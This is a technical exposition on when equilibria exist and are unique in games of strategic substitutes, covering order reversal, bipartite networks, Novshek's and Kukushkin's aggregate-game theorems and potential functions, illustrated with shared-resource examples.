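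For a decreasing map, step 1 fails because x ≤ u now implies f(x) ≥ f(u). A decreasing map may also have no fixed point. For example, on the numbers from 0 to 1, suppose f(x) = 1 when x is at most 1/2 and f(x) = 0 when x is above 1/2. A fixed point would have to be 0 or 1, since f takes no other values, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. Tarski's construction gives u = 1/2, but f(1/2) = 1. Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, calls the analogue of Tarski's theorem for decreasing maps "just wrong" and adds that games of strategic substitutes without equilibria are easy to produce.

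Any map from this interval to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so its graph can miss the diagonal only by jumping down across it, as it does here. Tarski proved a version of the theorem for functions that may go up or down but have no downward jumps. Amir and De Castro (2013), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses*, point out that economists rediscovered special cases of it several times. Tarski's version doesn't apply to a decreasing function with jumps, because those jumps are all downward.

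### Two users

With two users, reversing the order of one user's choices solves the problem. We replace user 2's choice x_2 with z = 10 − x_2, the number of units that user 2 holds back. User 1 wants to use more when user 2 holds back more, and user 2 wants to hold back more when user 1 uses more. Therefore x_1 and z are strategic complements, and Tarski's theorem applies.

In the running example without the licence, user 1's best response becomes 1 + z/2, and user 2's best amount to hold back becomes 4 + x_1/2. Both now slope upward, although we have changed only how we describe user 2's choice. They intersect at x_1 = 4 and z = 6, which is the same equilibrium as before, with 4 units each.

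We can also see this without relabeling. We start with some usage by user 1, find user 2's best response to it, and then find user 1's best response to that. Each step reverses the order, so the combined map is increasing and has a fixed point even if the best responses jump.

With the licence fee, the best response to 0 is 6 and the best response to 6 is 0. So there are two equilibria, and in each one user buys the licence and the other stays out. The active user nets 36 − 25 = 11. Arguments from continuity and concavity had not settled whether an equilibrium exists in this case.

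Vives (1990) used lattice methods to study equilibria when payoffs need not be quasi-concave. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, credit Vives with showing that competition in quantities between two firms becomes a game of complements when one firm's quantities are ranked in reverse. This holds for any continuous cost functions, provided that a higher quantity from one firm lowers the other's marginal revenue. Milgrom and Roberts apply the same reversal to two firms deciding when to explore for oil. If one firm is likely to drill early, the other has more reason to wait and learn from the result. The game becomes one of complements if more frequent drilling counts as "higher" for one firm and less frequent drilling as "higher" for the other.

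*Strategic complementarity in games* notes that the method also extends to choices with several dimensions. Suppose two skippers each choose how many days to fish on each of two grounds, with a separate limit for each ground. They have an equilibrium if their payoffs are continuous, have decreasing differences between skippers and are supermodular within each skipper's own choice. Reversing both of one skipper's entries preserves this supermodularity. The limits have to be separate because the possible choices would not form a lattice under a single cap on a skipper's total days.

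But each user's best response must fall as the other's choice rises. This condition fails for a poacher who wants to hunt when the warden is away and a warden who wants to patrol when the poacher is hunting. However we order their choices, one best response rises and the other falls, so the combined map is decreasing. This is usually called a *discoordination game*, and *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) uses it as a standard example of a game without an equilibrium in pure strategies.

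Amir and De Castro showed that an equilibrium exists when two users each choose a single number from an interval, the first user's best response is continuous and decreasing, and the second's has no upward jumps. So only the first user has to treat usage as a substitute throughout. The second might use more as the first's usage begins to rise, as a dominant contestant does, and then suddenly stop using the resource.

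### What reversing the order does not predict

Tarski's theorem gives a largest and a smallest equilibrium, but only in the reversed order. In the licence example, user 1 puts in 6 units and user 2 none in the "largest" equilibrium, and they swap in the "smallest". In the original order, neither equilibrium is larger than the other, and total usage is 6 in both. Milgrom and Roberts note that, when two firms compete in quantities, each firm does best in the equilibrium where its rival's output and profit are lowest. Tarski's theorem does not determine which user will get the equilibrium that is better for them.

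The reversed order also makes the effects of a change harder to predict. If a better road to the fishery gives both users a reason to fish more, it pushes x_1 up but z down. The standard result for games of complements doesn't apply, because it covers only changes that push every choice in the same direction.

*Strategic complementarity in games* notes more generally that a modeller who already knew a game's equilibria could usually construct an order that makes it a game of strategic complements. This isn't very useful in practice, and the survey concludes that complementarities have little predictive power without further structure.

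### Three users on a ring

Reversing one user's choices is not enough when three users, A, B and C, all affect one another. If we reverse A's choices, A becomes a complement to B and C, but B and C are still substitutes for each other. If we then reverse B's choices, B and C become complements, but A and B become substitutes again.

No other method can prove existence for every such game, because some, like the ring of three users described earlier, have no equilibrium. The following payoffs produce the ring's behaviour. Let A, B and C each choose heavy or light use. Light use always gives a payoff of 0. Heavy use gives 1.5, minus 2 if the previous user on the ring chooses heavy use, and minus 1 if the next user does. These numbers come from applying a construction in Neary's *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (2026) to three users.

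| Previous user | Next user | Payoff from heavy use | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | 1.5 | Heavy |
| Light | Heavy | 0.5 | Heavy |
| Heavy | Light | −0.5 | Light |
| Heavy | Heavy | −1.5 | Light |

Heavy use by either neighbour always lowers a user's gain from heavy use, so this is a game of strategic substitutes. But the previous user has the larger effect, and each user's best response is always to do the opposite of the previous user.

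Three users in a ring can't all choose the opposite of the user before them. If only A is heavy, for example, C would gain 0.5 by becoming heavy too, and A would then gain 0.5 by becoming light. B reverses A's choice, C reverses B's, and A reverses C's. Together, these three reversals form a decreasing map that sends heavy to light and light to heavy, like the jump from 1 to 0.

Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium if users may randomise. If every user is heavy with probability p, the average payoff from heavy use is 1.5 − 3p, so users are indifferent when p is 1/2. This is the only equilibrium. However the three users' random choices turn out, at least one user will wish they had chosen differently.

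An equilibrium would also exist if users, still in a ring, could choose any usage from 0 to 1 instead of all or nothing. Suppose each unit of usage earns 1.5, minus twice the previous user's usage and minus the next user's usage. Each user's payoff is then continuous, and linear in the user's own usage, so the theorem at the start of the section applies. One equilibrium is for every user to choose 1/2.

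### Networks that split into two groups

Neary worked out exactly when relabelling can turn substitutes into complements. Each user in his model chooses between a lower and a higher action, and a link joins two users if at least one of them affects the other's incentive to choose the higher action. These links form a network, which is bipartite if we can split the users into two groups so that every link runs between the groups.

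Wells along a narrow valley are an example, if each well draws down the water only at the wells next to it. The odd-numbered wells form one group and the even-numbered wells the other. Wells around a lake split this way only if there is an even number of them, because with an odd number two neighbours end up in the same group.

Neary first proves that relabelling actions can turn a game of strategic substitutes into one of strategic complements, or the reverse, if and only if the network is bipartite. Swapping the names of one user's two actions reverses the strategic effect along every link to that user. If both users on a link swap, the effect reverses twice and so is unchanged. Relabelling therefore works only if exactly one user on every link swaps.

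- If the network is bipartite, let everyone in one group swap. Every link then has exactly one user who has swapped.
- If relabelling works, the users who swapped form one group and those who did not form the other. No link can join two members of the same group, so the network is bipartite.

A network is bipartite if and only if it has no odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of users. Users who swapped and users who didn't would have to alternate around such a loop, which is impossible with an odd number.

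Neary also proves that a network is bipartite if and only if every two-action game of strategic substitutes on it has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

To prove one direction, we relabel the game on a bipartite network so that it becomes one of strategic complements, which has an equilibrium. Relabelling preserves equilibria, so the original game has one too. Neary suggests that methods for finding all the equilibria of a game of complements might therefore also work here.

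For the other direction, Neary takes any network with an odd cycle and constructs a game on it that has no equilibrium. Light use pays everyone 0. For a user on the cycle with d neighbours, heavy use pays d − 1/2, minus d if the previous user on the cycle is heavy and minus 1 for each of the other neighbours who is heavy. If the previous user is light, heavy use pays at least 1/2, even if all the other neighbours are heavy. If the previous user is heavy, it pays at most −1/2. So each user on the cycle wants to do the opposite of the previous one, whatever anyone else does. For users off the cycle, heavy use pays −1, minus 1 for each heavy neighbour, so they always choose light. An equilibrium would require heavy and light use to alternate around the cycle, which is impossible because the cycle is odd.

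Neary points out that reversal also works with more than two actions on a bipartite network, whenever each user's choices have a complete order, such as pumping rates from low to high. The well owners in the valley could then have many pumping rates and pay fixed costs, and an equilibrium would still exist as long as each owner always had a best response.

### Equilibria on other networks

On a network with an odd cycle, Neary's theorem implies that at least one game of substitutes has no equilibrium, but a particular game on that network may still have one. The constructed game gives one neighbour much more influence than the others, which is far from true in many real situations.

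Suppose each user on a network wants to differ from as many neighbours as possible, and each link matters equally to the users at both ends. Whenever a user gains by switching, the number of links between users with different choices goes up. That number can't exceed the total number of links, so eventually no user can gain by switching, and the users have reached an equilibrium. This holds even if the network contains odd cycles. On a triangle, for example, one heavy user and two light users are in equilibrium.

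The argument fails on the ring of three because influence there is one-sided. *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (2013) represents this by giving each link a direction, so that only one of the two users is trying to differ from the other. When a user switches to differ from the previous user in the ring, the switch may create a new match with the next user, and only the next user is trying to avoid that match.

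*Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) cites work by Bramoullé and colleagues showing that a broad class of network games with linear best responses also has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

When a resource is fully shared, everyone affects everyone else, so any three users form a triangle, which is an odd cycle, and relabelling works only when there are two users. An equilibrium still exists in the running example with three users, no licence, and only two options, 2 units or 5, even though usage is indivisible and the network is a triangle. If one user uses 5 units and the others use 2 each, total usage is 9. The heavy user nets 15 and would net 12 by cutting back to 2, while each light user nets 6 and would net nothing by going up to 5. In this game, unlike the one on the ring, a user cares only about how much the others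 use in total.

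## Proving existence when only total usage matters

If each user cares only about how much the others use in total, decreasing best responses guarantee an equilibrium for any number of users. The result requires that each user choose a single number from a closed and bounded set and always have a best response. It holds even if payoffs jump or have several peaks, or if usage comes in whole units. It comes from the study of Cournot equilibrium, which is the Nash equilibrium of a market where several firms decide how much of the same good to produce.

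### Novshek's theorem

*On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium* (Novshek, 1985) proves that an equilibrium exists for any number of firms if each firm's marginal revenue, the extra revenue from one more unit, falls as the others' total output rises. The firms' costs can differ and don't have to be convex.

For a shared resource, we can read the price as the average return A(X) and output as usage. A user's revenue is then x_i A(X). The 1984 working-paper version gives the conditions in full:

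- The average return is continuous and falls smoothly until it reaches zero at some finite total usage, where it stays.
- Up to that point, A′(X) + X A″(X) is at most zero.
- A user's cost never falls as the user's own usage rises. If the cost jumps at some usage, the user pays the lower amount at exactly that usage.

The second condition and the falling return together ensure that every user passes the test for strategic substitutes. The third condition allows licence fees, bulk discounts and almost any other cost. In the running example, the return is 13 − X and we can treat the outside return as a cost of 1 per unit, so an equilibrium exists whatever fixed costs we add.

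Novshek compares this with a 1964 theorem by McManus, which allows the return to fall in any way but requires identical firms with convex costs. With convex costs, a best response can only jump up. As in Tarski's result for functions without downward jumps, it must then meet the line where a firm uses as much as the average of the others, and there all firms use the same amount. Fixed costs make best responses jump down, so this argument no longer works.

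### The backward reply

Each user faces a different Y_i, which makes it awkward to combine their best responses. Total usage is the same for everyone, so Novshek works with that instead. A usage x_i is a backward reply to total usage X if it is a best response for user i when the others use X − x_i. A user can have several backward replies to the same total, or none.

In the running example, the best response is (12 − Y_i)/2. Substituting X − x_i for Y_i gives

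x_i = 12 − X

for totals between 6 and 12. Above 12 the backward reply is zero. Below 6 there isn't one, because a user who responds optimally always brings total usage to at least 6.

A list of usages is an equilibrium exactly when the usages add up to X and each is a backward reply to X. We therefore only have to find one number, X, even if there are hundreds of users. With n users, n(12 − X) = X, so X = 12n/(n + 1), which is 8 for two users and 9 for three.

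### Three users with a fixed cost

Suppose three users each pay a fixed cost of 10 if they use the resource at all. The best positive usage is still (12 − Y_i)/2, which earns (12 − Y_i)²/4 before the fixed cost. This covers the fixed cost only if Y_i is at most 12 − 2√10, or about 5.68. At that point the best response drops from about 3.16 to zero.

| Total usage | Backward replies |
|---|---|
| Below 5.68 | None |
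| 5.68 to 6 | 0 |
| 6 to 8.84 | 0 or 12 − X |
| Above 8.84 | 0 |

All active users must therefore use the same amount, 12 − X. If k of them are active, total usage is 12k/(k + 1).

| Active users | Usage of each | Net payoff of each | Best net payoff from entering | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 − 10 = 26 | 9 − 10 = −1 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 4 − 10 = −6 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 9 − 10 = −1 | No one left to enter | No |

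When all three users are active, each sees the other two using 6 units in total. A user's best positive choice is then 3 units, but they lose 1 by using them, so each would rather leave. If nobody is active, any user could gain 26 by entering. That leaves six equilibria, three with one active user and three with two.

### How the construction works

Novshek finds an equilibrium by starting with a high total and lowering it.

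1. Start at a total so high that everyone's backward reply is zero. The replies add up to less than X.
2. Lower X gradually and let each user's reply change continuously with it.
3. At some totals, a user gains a new, higher range of backward replies. Move such users up one at a time, each to the highest reply that keeps the sum at or below X. Leave a user where they are if no higher reply fits.
4. Stop when the replies add up to X.

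In the example, all three users stay at zero until X falls to 8.84, where a usage of 3.16 also becomes a backward reply. Moving one user up brings the sum to 3.16, and moving a second brings it to 6.32. Moving the third would bring it to 9.49, which is more than 8.84, so that user stays at zero. As X falls further, the two active users each increase their usage to 12 − X. At X = 8 they use 4 units each, and the sum equals X. Which two users become active depends only on the order in which we move them up. The procedure never reaches the equilibria with one active user, and it doesn't need to, because one equilibrium is enough to prove existence.

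The procedure can get stuck if one user's best response falls by more than one unit for each unit the others add. That user's backward reply then rises with total usage over some range, and the path the user has been following can end as X falls. Novshek then raises X again. The other users retrace their paths, while the stuck user follows the rising range to a usage that was skipped on the way down because it would have pushed the sum above X. X minus the sum is therefore positive at the start and negative at the end. The other users' replies can only fall as X rises, so any jumps in them increase this difference and cannot take it down past zero. The difference must therefore equal zero at some X, where there is an equilibrium.

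The theorem does not extend to an unlimited number of potential users. If infinitely many people could use the resource in the running example at no fixed cost, everyone would stay out at a total of 12 and everyone would want to enter at any total slightly below it, so neither is an equilibrium. The fixed cost of 10 solves this problem because two active users with 4 units each are enough to keep everyone else out, however many potential users there are.

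### What happens when the condition fails

Novshek also proved a converse. Suppose the average return meets the other conditions, but A′ + x_i A″ is positive at some x_i and Y_i where x_i brings in more revenue than any smaller usage would against the same Y_i. Then no equilibrium exists for some number of users and some cost functions that meet his conditions. He includes the revenue requirement because a violation doesn't matter at a usage no user would ever choose. A particular game with such a violation may still have an equilibrium, but the existence theorem can't be extended to cover every such game.

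His proof combines one large user, who uses slightly more when total usage rises, with many tiny users, who each either pay a set-up cost to take part or stay out. The contest for a prize of 100 gives a small example of this. One large user pays 1 per unit of effort. Four small boats have no costs and always put in one unit each, which is the most they can. A fifth boat has the same capacity but must pay 4.6 to go out.

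If the fifth boat stays in port, the large user's best response is 16. The fifth boat could then earn 100/21, or about 4.76, by going out, which is more than the cost. But if it goes out, the large user's best response rises to 17.36. The boat then earns only about 4.47, which is less than the cost, so it would do better to stay in port and there is no equilibrium.

An equilibrium can fail to exist even without fixed costs. In another of Novshek's examples, two firms have constant unit costs of about 1.10 and 0.95. As total output rises, the price falls quickly to about 1.01, then barely falls until output reaches about 5.3, and then collapses. The low-cost firm produces about half a unit if its rival produces almost nothing. Once the rival's output exceeds 0.05, the low-cost firm earns more by giving up the high price and expanding until total output is about 5.3. The rival shuts down at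 the resulting price. The low-cost firm then cuts back to half a unit, and the rival wants to start producing again.

### Kukushkin's proof and whole units

Novshek gives the main argument for the case in which users gain new ranges of replies at only finitely many points, then explains how to adapt it to infinitely many. Kukushkin doubted that Novshek's text contained a real proof, but praised the "mysterious beauty" of the construction. In *A fixed-point theorem for decreasing mappings* (1994), Kukushkin modified the argument to make it rigorous. The new proof also covers discrete models, such as those in which usage is measured in whole boats.

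When users must choose whole units, a decreasing best response falls in steps. Each step is a downward jump, much like the one a fixed cost creates, and the existence result still holds because it doesn't require users to be able to choose the amounts in between. If the three users with the fixed cost of 10 must choose whole numbers, all six equilibria remain. Ties between best responses add six more, in which one user chooses 5 units, another 3 and the last none.

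Kukushkin's later work also relaxes the requirement that best responses fall no matter how users break ties. With weakly decreasing differences, it is enough that each user's largest best response never rises as others' total usage increases. The original game then has an equilibrium in which all users choose their largest best response.

### An exact potential for the running example

There is another way to prove existence, which replaces the search for a consistent total with a single maximisation problem. Monderer and Shapley (1996) introduced the idea of an exact potential, which is one function of everyone's usage that changes by exactly as much as a user's payoff whenever that user alone changes usage. For the running example without the fixed cost, it is

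P = 12X − Σx_i² − Σ_(i<j) x_i x_j,

where the last sum counts each pair of users once. Differentiating with respect to x_i gives 12 − 2x_i − Y_i. This is the same as 12 − X − x_i, the user's marginal payoff. We can also collect all the terms that contain x_i, which gives x_i(12 − x_i − Y_i), the user's whole payoff. The remaining terms do not depend on x_i.

P is continuous and each user's usage lies between 0 and 10, so P has a maximum. At the usage levels that maximize P, no user can raise P by changing only their own usage, so no user can raise their own payoff either. With three users, the maximum is 54, reached when each uses 3 units.

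A fixed cost depends only on the user's own choice, so we still have an exact potential after subtracting 10 from P for each active user. This new potential equals 28 when two users use 4 units each, 26 when one user uses 6, and 24 when three users use 3 each. The potential is largest at the equilibria with two active users. The others are also equilibria, because no single user can raise the potential by changing their own usage.

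The potential does not measure the users' total net payoff, which is 26 when one user is active and only 12 when two are.

Exact potentials are rare for payoffs of the form x_i A(X) − c_i(x_i). If an exact potential P exists, the effect of x_j on user i's marginal payoff must equal the effect of x_i on user j's, because both are the same second derivative of P. The first effect is A′ + x_i A″ and the second is A′ + x_j A″. These are equal at all usages only if A″ is zero, so the average return must fall linearly with total usage. The server example has no exact potential because its average return curves downward.

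Curved costs cause no such problem if everyone bears them equally. *Cournot tatonnement and potentials* (Kukushkin, 2012) describes users who send flows along fixed paths through a network. Every user whose path includes a given link bears the same cost for it, which depends on the link's total flow. Adding up all the users' rewards and subtracting each link's cost once gives an exact potential, whatever the shape of the costs.

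### Potentials that track only best responses

To prove existence, a function does not have to match the size of every payoff change. Game theorists have defined several weaker kinds of potential:

- With a **best-reply potential**, the usages that maximise the function for one user, given the others' usage, are exactly that user's best responses.
- With a **pseudo-potential**, every usage that maximises the function in this way is a best response, but some best responses may not maximise it.
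- A **Cournot potential** is an ordering of lists of usages in which the list moves up whenever a user switches from a worse reply to a best response. The ordering need not come from a numerical function.

A list that maximises a best-reply potential or a pseudo-potential is an equilibrium. A Cournot potential, which is an ordering of the lists, guarantees an equilibrium if there are finitely many lists. It might not if usage is divisible, and Kukushkin points to a continuous two-player game that has a Cournot potential but no equilibrium. One remedy is to require that whenever a sequence of lists keeps moving up the ordering, its limit ranks above the list it started from.

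Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2006), in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, showed that games of strategic complements and games of strategic substitutes with suitable aggregation are pseudo-potential games. They concluded that an equilibrium exists even if players' choice sets are not convex, as when firms produce indivisible goods. They adapted a trick that Huang (2002) had used for a different purpose. Kukushkin (2005) modified their pseudo-potential function and extended it to more aggregates.

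The function uses only the best responses and not the payoffs behind them. For each usage x, let y_i(x) be the level of the others' usage against which x is user i's best response. This is the best-response curve with its axes swapped. The potential is

P = Σ_i (area under y_i from 0 to x_i) − Σ_(i<j) x_i x_j.

If only user i changes usage, P changes at the rate y_i(x_i) − Y_i. In the server example, sending 2 jobs a second would be a user's best response if the others sent 5. If the others actually send 3, the best response is about 3.55, so a user sending 2 is sending too little, and P rises at a rate of 5 − 3 = 2 as the user sends more. Above the best response, y_i(x_i) is lower than Y_i, so P falls as the user sends more.

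In the running example, y_i(x) is 12 − 2x and the area under it is 12x − x². Adding these areas and subtracting the products gives the exact potential again, at least for usages up to 6, and no player's best response exceeds 6.

With a fixed cost of 10, a usage strictly between 0 and 3.16 is never a best response, whatever the others use. The construction fills this gap by setting y_i(x) to 5.68, the level of others' usage at which the best response jumps, for every x in the gap. If the others use exactly 5.68, P is flat across the gap, so a usage of 2 could maximise P without being a best response. We can avoid this by leaving out usages that are never best responses.

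If best responses survive limits, existence then follows in three steps:

1. Keep only the usages that are a best response to something the others could do. For each user, these form a closed and bounded set.
2. P is continuous, so it has a largest value among the remaining lists.
3. Suppose some user's usage there were not a best response. Because best responses are decreasing, P would be higher if the user switched to one. This contradicts step 2, so every usage is a best response.

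In *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, Kukushkin (2015) removed the assumption that the limit of a sequence of best responses is itself a best response. This lets us fix a tie-breaking rule in advance, as long as the resulting choices never rise with the others' usage. For example, there is an equilibrium in which every user who is indifferent between entering and staying out stays out.

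### Which aggregates qualify

On many shared resources, neighbours affect a user more than distant users do, so the plain sum is the wrong aggregate. Kukushkin's construction allows each user to respond to a different weighted sum of the others' usage, provided that the weights are reciprocal, so that j's weight in i's sum equals i's weight in j's. The potential then multiplies each product x_i x_j by the weight for that pair and is otherwise unchanged.

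In Kukushkin's example, the owners of neighbouring car parks decide how much lighting to install. Light from one car park spills over to the others and reduces everyone's insurance costs, so each owner wants less lighting when the neighbours have more. The spillover depends mainly on distance, which is the same in both directions, so reciprocal weights are plausible. The same reasoning could apply to the wells around a lake, where the method of reversing some of the choices fails if the number of wells is odd. An equilibrium still exists if the two wells in each pair draw down each other's water equally and each owner's best response falls as the weighted sum rises.

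The aggregates may also contain products of the others' usages. With three users, A could respond to x_B + x_C + ½x_B x_C, so heavy use by both B and C does more harm than the sum of their separate effects. B's and C's aggregates must then contain the corresponding products with the same coefficient. Kukushkin had no specific application for such terms but saw no reason to exclude them. One can also replace each usage with an increasing function of it, such as its square.

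Jensen (2010) found a more general condition, which Kukushkin's 2015 paper adopts. All the users' aggregates must come from a single function g of everyone's usage. For each user i, g must equal a function F_i of i's aggregate and i's own usage x_i, plus a term that does not depend on x_i. The derivative of F_i with respect to the aggregate must rise with x_i. For reciprocal weighted sums, g is the sum of the weighted products x_i x_j over all pairs. The terms containing x_i equal x_i times i's aggregate, so their derivative with respect to the aggregate is x_i. Each pair appears only once in g, so both users must have the same weight for that pair.

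In *Equilibria in a class of aggregative location games*, Harks and Klimm (2015) note that Jensen also allowed a user's choice to have several dimensions, although the aggregate of the others' choices is still a single number.

The ring of three users with no equilibrium does not satisfy these conditions. Each user gives the previous user a weight of 2 and the next user a weight of 1. Rescaling each user's aggregate separately can sometimes make unequal weights reciprocal. With three users and positive weights, this works only if the product of the weights around the loop is the same in both directions. On the ring, the products are 8 and 1.

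Removing just one user's effect on another can destroy an equilibrium. In an example by Kukushkin, user 1 can use 0 or 1 units, user 2 can use 0 or 2, and user 3 can use 0 or 3. User 1 stays out if the others use at least 3 in total, and user 3 stays out if the others use at least 2. User 2 responds only to user 1, staying out whenever user 1 is active. User 1 therefore does the opposite of user 3, user 3 does the opposite of user 2, and user 2 does the opposite of user 1, so there is no equilibrium. If user 2 also stayed out whenever user 3 was active, everyone would respond to the others' total usage, and there would be an equilibrium in which user 3 uses 3 units and the others use none.

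One-way effects don't rule out an equilibrium when they follow a strict hierarchy. On an irrigation canal, for example, farmers upstream affect those downstream but not the reverse. Kukushkin shows that an equilibrium exists however higher-ranked users affect those below them, provided that users of equal rank affect each other reciprocally and everyone's best responses move in the right direction as the aggregate changes. We can find an equilibrium among the farmers at the head of the canal first and then work downstream.

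A different argument proves that an equilibrium exists for some aggregates that don't meet Jensen's condition. Kukushkin's examples include the largest and the smallest of the others' usages. For instance, a user on a shared radio channel might care only about the loudest transmitter.

An equilibrium may not exist when the sum is a list of numbers instead of a single number, even if every best response falls as the sum rises. In Kukushkin's example, three users each contribute to a different entry in a list of three numbers. The sum then shows each user's contribution separately, so each user can respond to just one other, as in the earlier ring without an equilibrium.

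### Several resources at once

With further structure, existence can sometimes be proved even when there are several totals. *Sensitivity Analysis for Convex Separable Optimization over Integral Polymatroids* (Harks, Klimm and Peis, 2016) studies users who each have a fixed number of whole units to divide among several resources. A skipper might have 6 days to divide among three fishing grounds, with at most 4 days on the two northern grounds combined. The limits on groups of resources must be submodular, meaning that they show diminishing returns as the group grows. A polymatroid is a set of allocations defined by limits of this kind.

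Each user's cost must be the sum of separate costs for each resource. If other users add a unit of load to a resource, the cost of a user's last unit there must not fall, and it must rise by no more than it would if that user added the unit. This second condition holds if the user's cost on each resource is their own load times a delay that rises with the total load at a constant or increasing rate. The condition rules out fixed costs of entry, but it allows users to distribute whole jobs across several servers, provided that no possible allocation overloads a server.

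Harks and colleagues prove existence by adding the users' units one at a time. Suppose users are in equilibrium with the units they have so far, and one user receives another. That user can respond optimally by placing the new unit on some resource and leaving the rest where they are. Only users of that resource might then want to move, and each needs to move only one unit. The extra load then passes from resource to resource. If the marginal costs of all the units are listed from highest to lowest, with a suitable adjustment for the extra load, each move lowers the first entry that changes, so the moves must eventually stop. The users are then in equilibrium again, and the next unit can be added.

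Submodular limits are necessary for a result this general. If a driver must take either roads a and c or roads b and d, swapping a for b alone does not produce a valid route, so the driver can't adjust one road at a time. For any set of limits that is not submodular, Harks and colleagues construct a two-player game with options of the same form and no equilibrium.

Harks and Klimm consider users who can choose any amount within a range but may use only one resource, like skippers whose licence is valid on one ground of their choice. An equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous, heavier use by others never helps, and a user's marginal payoff falls as the user's own usage and the total usage of the resource rise. Each skipper must also regard all the permitted grounds as equally good when they are equally crowded. They call this the most restrictive and controversial of their assumptions.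 With two skippers, an equilibrium exists even without it, but with more, some games meet all the other conditions but have no equilibrium.

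## Testing whether the equilibrium is unique

An existence proof doesn't establish how many equilibria there are. If there are several, an analyst cannot predict usage without a further argument about which one users will reach.

### What falling best responses rule out

Suppose each user has exactly one best response to the others' usage, and that this response never rises as the others use more. Then in any two different equilibria, some user uses more in the first and another uses more in the second. If instead every user used at least as much in equilibrium b as in equilibrium a, each would face at least as much usage by the others in b and so would use no more in b than in a, which would make the two equilibria the same.

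Roy and Sabarwal (2007), in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*, prove a more general version of the result that also allows some choices to be complements. They note that at most one equilibrium can have everyone using the same amount, since any two of those could be ranked, which the result rules out. An analyst who looks only for an equal split will therefore find at most one equilibrium, even if the game has others.

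The argument requires each best response to be unique. Suppose a licence in the two-user running example costs exactly 36. A user who expects the other to stay out is then indifferent between 0 and 6 units, and a user who expects the other to use 6 stays out. Both (0, 0) and (6, 0) are therefore equilibria, and (6, 0) is higher than (0, 0).

Even with unique best responses, there can be several equilibria that we cannot rank. Suppose two users have payoffs

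x_i(12 − x_i − 3x_j),

so a unit of the other's usage lowers a user's return three times as much as a unit of the user's own. The best response is (12 − 3x_j)/2, or zero once x_j reaches 4. If both use 2.4 units, each is responding optimally, and each nets 5.76. But 6 is the best response to 0, and 0 is the best response to 6, so (6, 0) and (0, 6) are also equilibria. In those, one user nets 36 and the other nothing.

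### The backward-reply argument

In this example, a user cuts back by 1.5 units for each unit the other adds. When only total usage matters, there is a single equilibrium if each user's best response is continuous in the others' usage Y_i and has a slope above −1 and at most zero, so that every user cuts back by less than the others add. The proof uses the backward reply, which is the best response written in terms of total usage X.

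1. If Y_i rises by one unit, user i's best response falls by less than one unit, so the sum of the two rises. A higher total X therefore always goes with a higher Y_i, and each X goes with at most one Y_i.
2. Since the best response never rises with Y_i, the backward reply never rises with X.
3. The sum of all the backward replies therefore never rises with X either. X itself does rise, so the two can be equal only once.
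4. That value of X determines every user's backward reply, and so the whole equilibrium.

The sum of the backward replies must also equal X for some value of X. When X is the largest amount that any user would choose if alone, that user's backward reply equals X, so the sum is at least X. As X grows from there, the sum never rises, so X eventually exceeds it.

If a best response has slope s, the backward reply has slope s/(1 + s). In the running example, s is −1/2 and the backward reply, 12 − X, has slope −1. Because this slope is negative, the equilibrium total found earlier, 12n/(n + 1), is the only one for any number of users n.

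When s is −3/2, the same formula gives a slope of +3. In the example with three equilibria, a user has two backward replies to any total X between 4 and 6, namely 0 and 3X − 12. If both users choose the second, their replies add up to X when X is 4.8. If only one does, they add up to X when X is 6.

We can see what happens at the boundary by replacing the 3 in that payoff with a number k.

| k | Slope of the best response | Equilibria |
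|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | (4, 4) |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | (3.43, 3.43) |
| 2 | −1 | Every way of dividing 6 units |
| 3 | −1.5 | (2.4, 2.4), (6, 0) and (0, 6) |

When k is 2, each user's best response is 6 minus the other's usage. Total usage is still unique, but any split of it between the users is an equilibrium, so the slope of the best response has to be strictly above −1 for the equilibrium to be unique.

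In *Joint Production Games and Share Functions*, Cornes and Hartley (2000) trace the argument to Reinhard Selten's 1970 work and say that Szidarovszky and Yakowitz used it in 1977 to prove that a Cournot market has a unique equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Uniqueness Results for Cournot Oligopolies Revisited*, von Mouche and Quartieri say that Ferenc Szidarovszky also developed the argument independently in 1970.

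Users don't have to be identical. Suppose one of the three users in the running example could earn 5 per unit elsewhere, and the other two could earn 1. The backward replies are then 8 − X for the first user and 12 − X for each of the others, and they add up to X only when X = 8. The two users who could earn 1 elsewhere use 4 units each, and the third uses none.

The third user is on the margin here, because the net return on a first unit, 8 − X, is zero. Economists call such an equilibrium degenerate. Some earlier uniqueness theorems assumed that equilibria were never degenerate. Gaudet and Salant (1991), in *Uniqueness of Cournot Equilibrium*, proved a uniqueness theorem without this assumption, which they say often fails in games with several stages.

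### Conditions on the return and the costs

For payoffs of the form x_i A(X) − c_i(x_i), we can check uniqueness without solving for best responses. There is at most one equilibrium if, for every user and at all relevant usages,

- A′(X) + x_i A″(X) ≤ 0, and
- A′(X) < c_i″(x_i).

The first condition is the test for strategic substitutes. The second keeps the slope of the best response above −1, and it always holds when costs are convex and the average return strictly falls.

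Von Mouche and Quartieri give a very short proof. Write user i's marginal payoff as

t_i(x_i, X) = A(X) + x_i A′(X) − c_i′(x_i).

If we treat x_i and X as separate variables, the first condition means that t_i never rises with X, and the second that it strictly falls with x_i. Suppose there are two different equilibria, a and b, and total usage in b is at least as high as in a. Then some user uses more in b. That user's marginal payoff must be lower in b, because x_i is higher and X is no lower. But the user could have used less in b and chose not to, so the marginal payoff in b is at least zero. The user could also have used more in a and chose not to, so the marginal payoff in a is at most zero. The marginal payoff therefore can't be lower in b, which is a contradiction.

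This result is due to Luis Corchón and had several predecessors in the 1970s and 1980s. Frank Hahn introduced the two conditions in 1962 to study whether a Cournot equilibrium is stable, and he assumed that there was only one. Von Mouche and Quartieri remark that Hahn did not seem to realise that the conditions also guarantee uniqueness.

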